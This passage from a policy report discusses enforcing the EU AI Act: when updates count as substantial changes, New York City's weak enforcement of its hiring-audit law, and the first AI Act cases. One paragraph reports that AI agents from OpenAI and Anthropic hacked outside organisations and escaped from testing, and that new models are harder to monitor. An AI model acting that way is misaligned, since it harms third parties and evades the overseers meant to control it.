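| The retailer retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Whether results for different groups stay within limits set in advance |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Whether the assessment covered those settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Whether the assessment planned for the replacement and its effect on accuracy |

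So the same retailer could change who gets an interview without touching the code. An inspector should compare the current system with the assessed one, as the law does. Ten updates that each lower women's chances of an interview by half a percentage point may look harmless one at a time, but together they lower them by five points.

The exception for planned changes makes sense, and the FDA's advance approval of updates follows similar logic. But Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A company could write that it may switch to any newer language model, and then treat every switch as planned. Under internal control, no outsider reads that statement before the system is sold. An inspector should accept a plan only if it is as specific as those the FDA approves.

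Even a properly planned update to one system can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. This changes what the ratings mean, so the second system may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has modified it. An authority that inspected either system alone might find nothing wrong.

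Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does, along with technical thresholds where possible. The Commission is preparing guidelines. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, and large software companies would gain from rules that allow routine updates without reassessment. The lists would also help inspectors show that a provider should have reassessed its system.

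A more philosophical proposal comes from Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. He starts from the old question of when an object remains the same object while its parts change. His answer for AI is that a system stays the same as long as three things do:

- its function, meaning what its designers built it to do;
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the list of standards it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
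- its trustworthiness level, meaning how well it meets those standards overall.

Ferrario applies his test to a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system every night for a month, adds fairness rules and changes how it explains its decisions, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but doctors find the explanations useless. Under the test, it is now a new system unless the provider planned for the changes in advance.

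The example shows why an inspector should not rely on accuracy alone. As a legal rule, though, the test would be too strict, because an update that only improved the system would also change its level and so create a new system. Somebody would also have to decide how to weigh fairness against accuracy in a single score. Ferrario offers the test as a way of thinking about audits, not as a compliance procedure.

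His other point, that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same, affects recalls more immediately. Suppose two resellers sell the banned CV-screening tool under their own names, with different settings. If these count as separate systems, the authority may have to evaluate each from the beginning. Ferrario would compare their functions, profiles and levels. For a recall, it may be enough to check more simply whether the other products contain the same faulty model and make the same mistakes. An authority can do this by comparing the model files and running the same test on each product.

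### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has provided the fullest test so far of an agency that enforces rules on hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the audit, and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

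For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in 20 had a visible audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that largely replace or strongly influence a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

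The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the enforcing agency. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and assessed whether the agency had designed and implemented an effective enforcement system. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in findings published in December 2025. The reasons included poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews of companies.

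For the same 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Some of the 17 may have been lawful, and one company may account for several. But even if only half were real violations, the department missed most of them. Applicants most need an inspector when employers do not disclose that they use AI or do not post an audit, and the department had particular difficulty in those cases.

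The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements.

New York's inspectors had an easier task than EU authorities will have, because much of their work was checking whether a document existed. EU authorities will have to judge whether a model is accurate and fair. They will, however, have a database of systems to start from, while New York has no register of the employers that use such tools.

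If inspectors recognised only one violation in 17, as in New York, an authority that inspected 50 of the 1,000 systems would have an 86% chance of finding no violations, instead of 7%. Improving the inspections would help more than adding to their number. New York learned about the problem only because a second team repeated the work, and EU countries could ask their national audit offices to repeat a sample of AI inspections.

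### Enforcement of the AI Act so far

The best-known cases under the AI Act concern general-purpose models, whose developers already have duties under it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, and the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing one.

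In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One legal question was whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies never meant to test their agents on those organisations, so it is debatable which rule applies.

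By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, The Future Society and other campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about their test results.

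There is no comparable record for high-risk systems because the main duties do not apply yet. The duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

National authorities can already act against prohibited practices, most of which have been illegal since February 2025. A ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Member states compared their experience of market surveillance and these prohibitions at a European AI Board meeting on 18 November.

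Authorities that want practice with high-risk systems before December 2027 could ask companies to volunteer for trial inspections. The UK's data protection regulator found serious faults in hiring tools that way. An authority could also use a trial to check whether its staff can recognise a violation.
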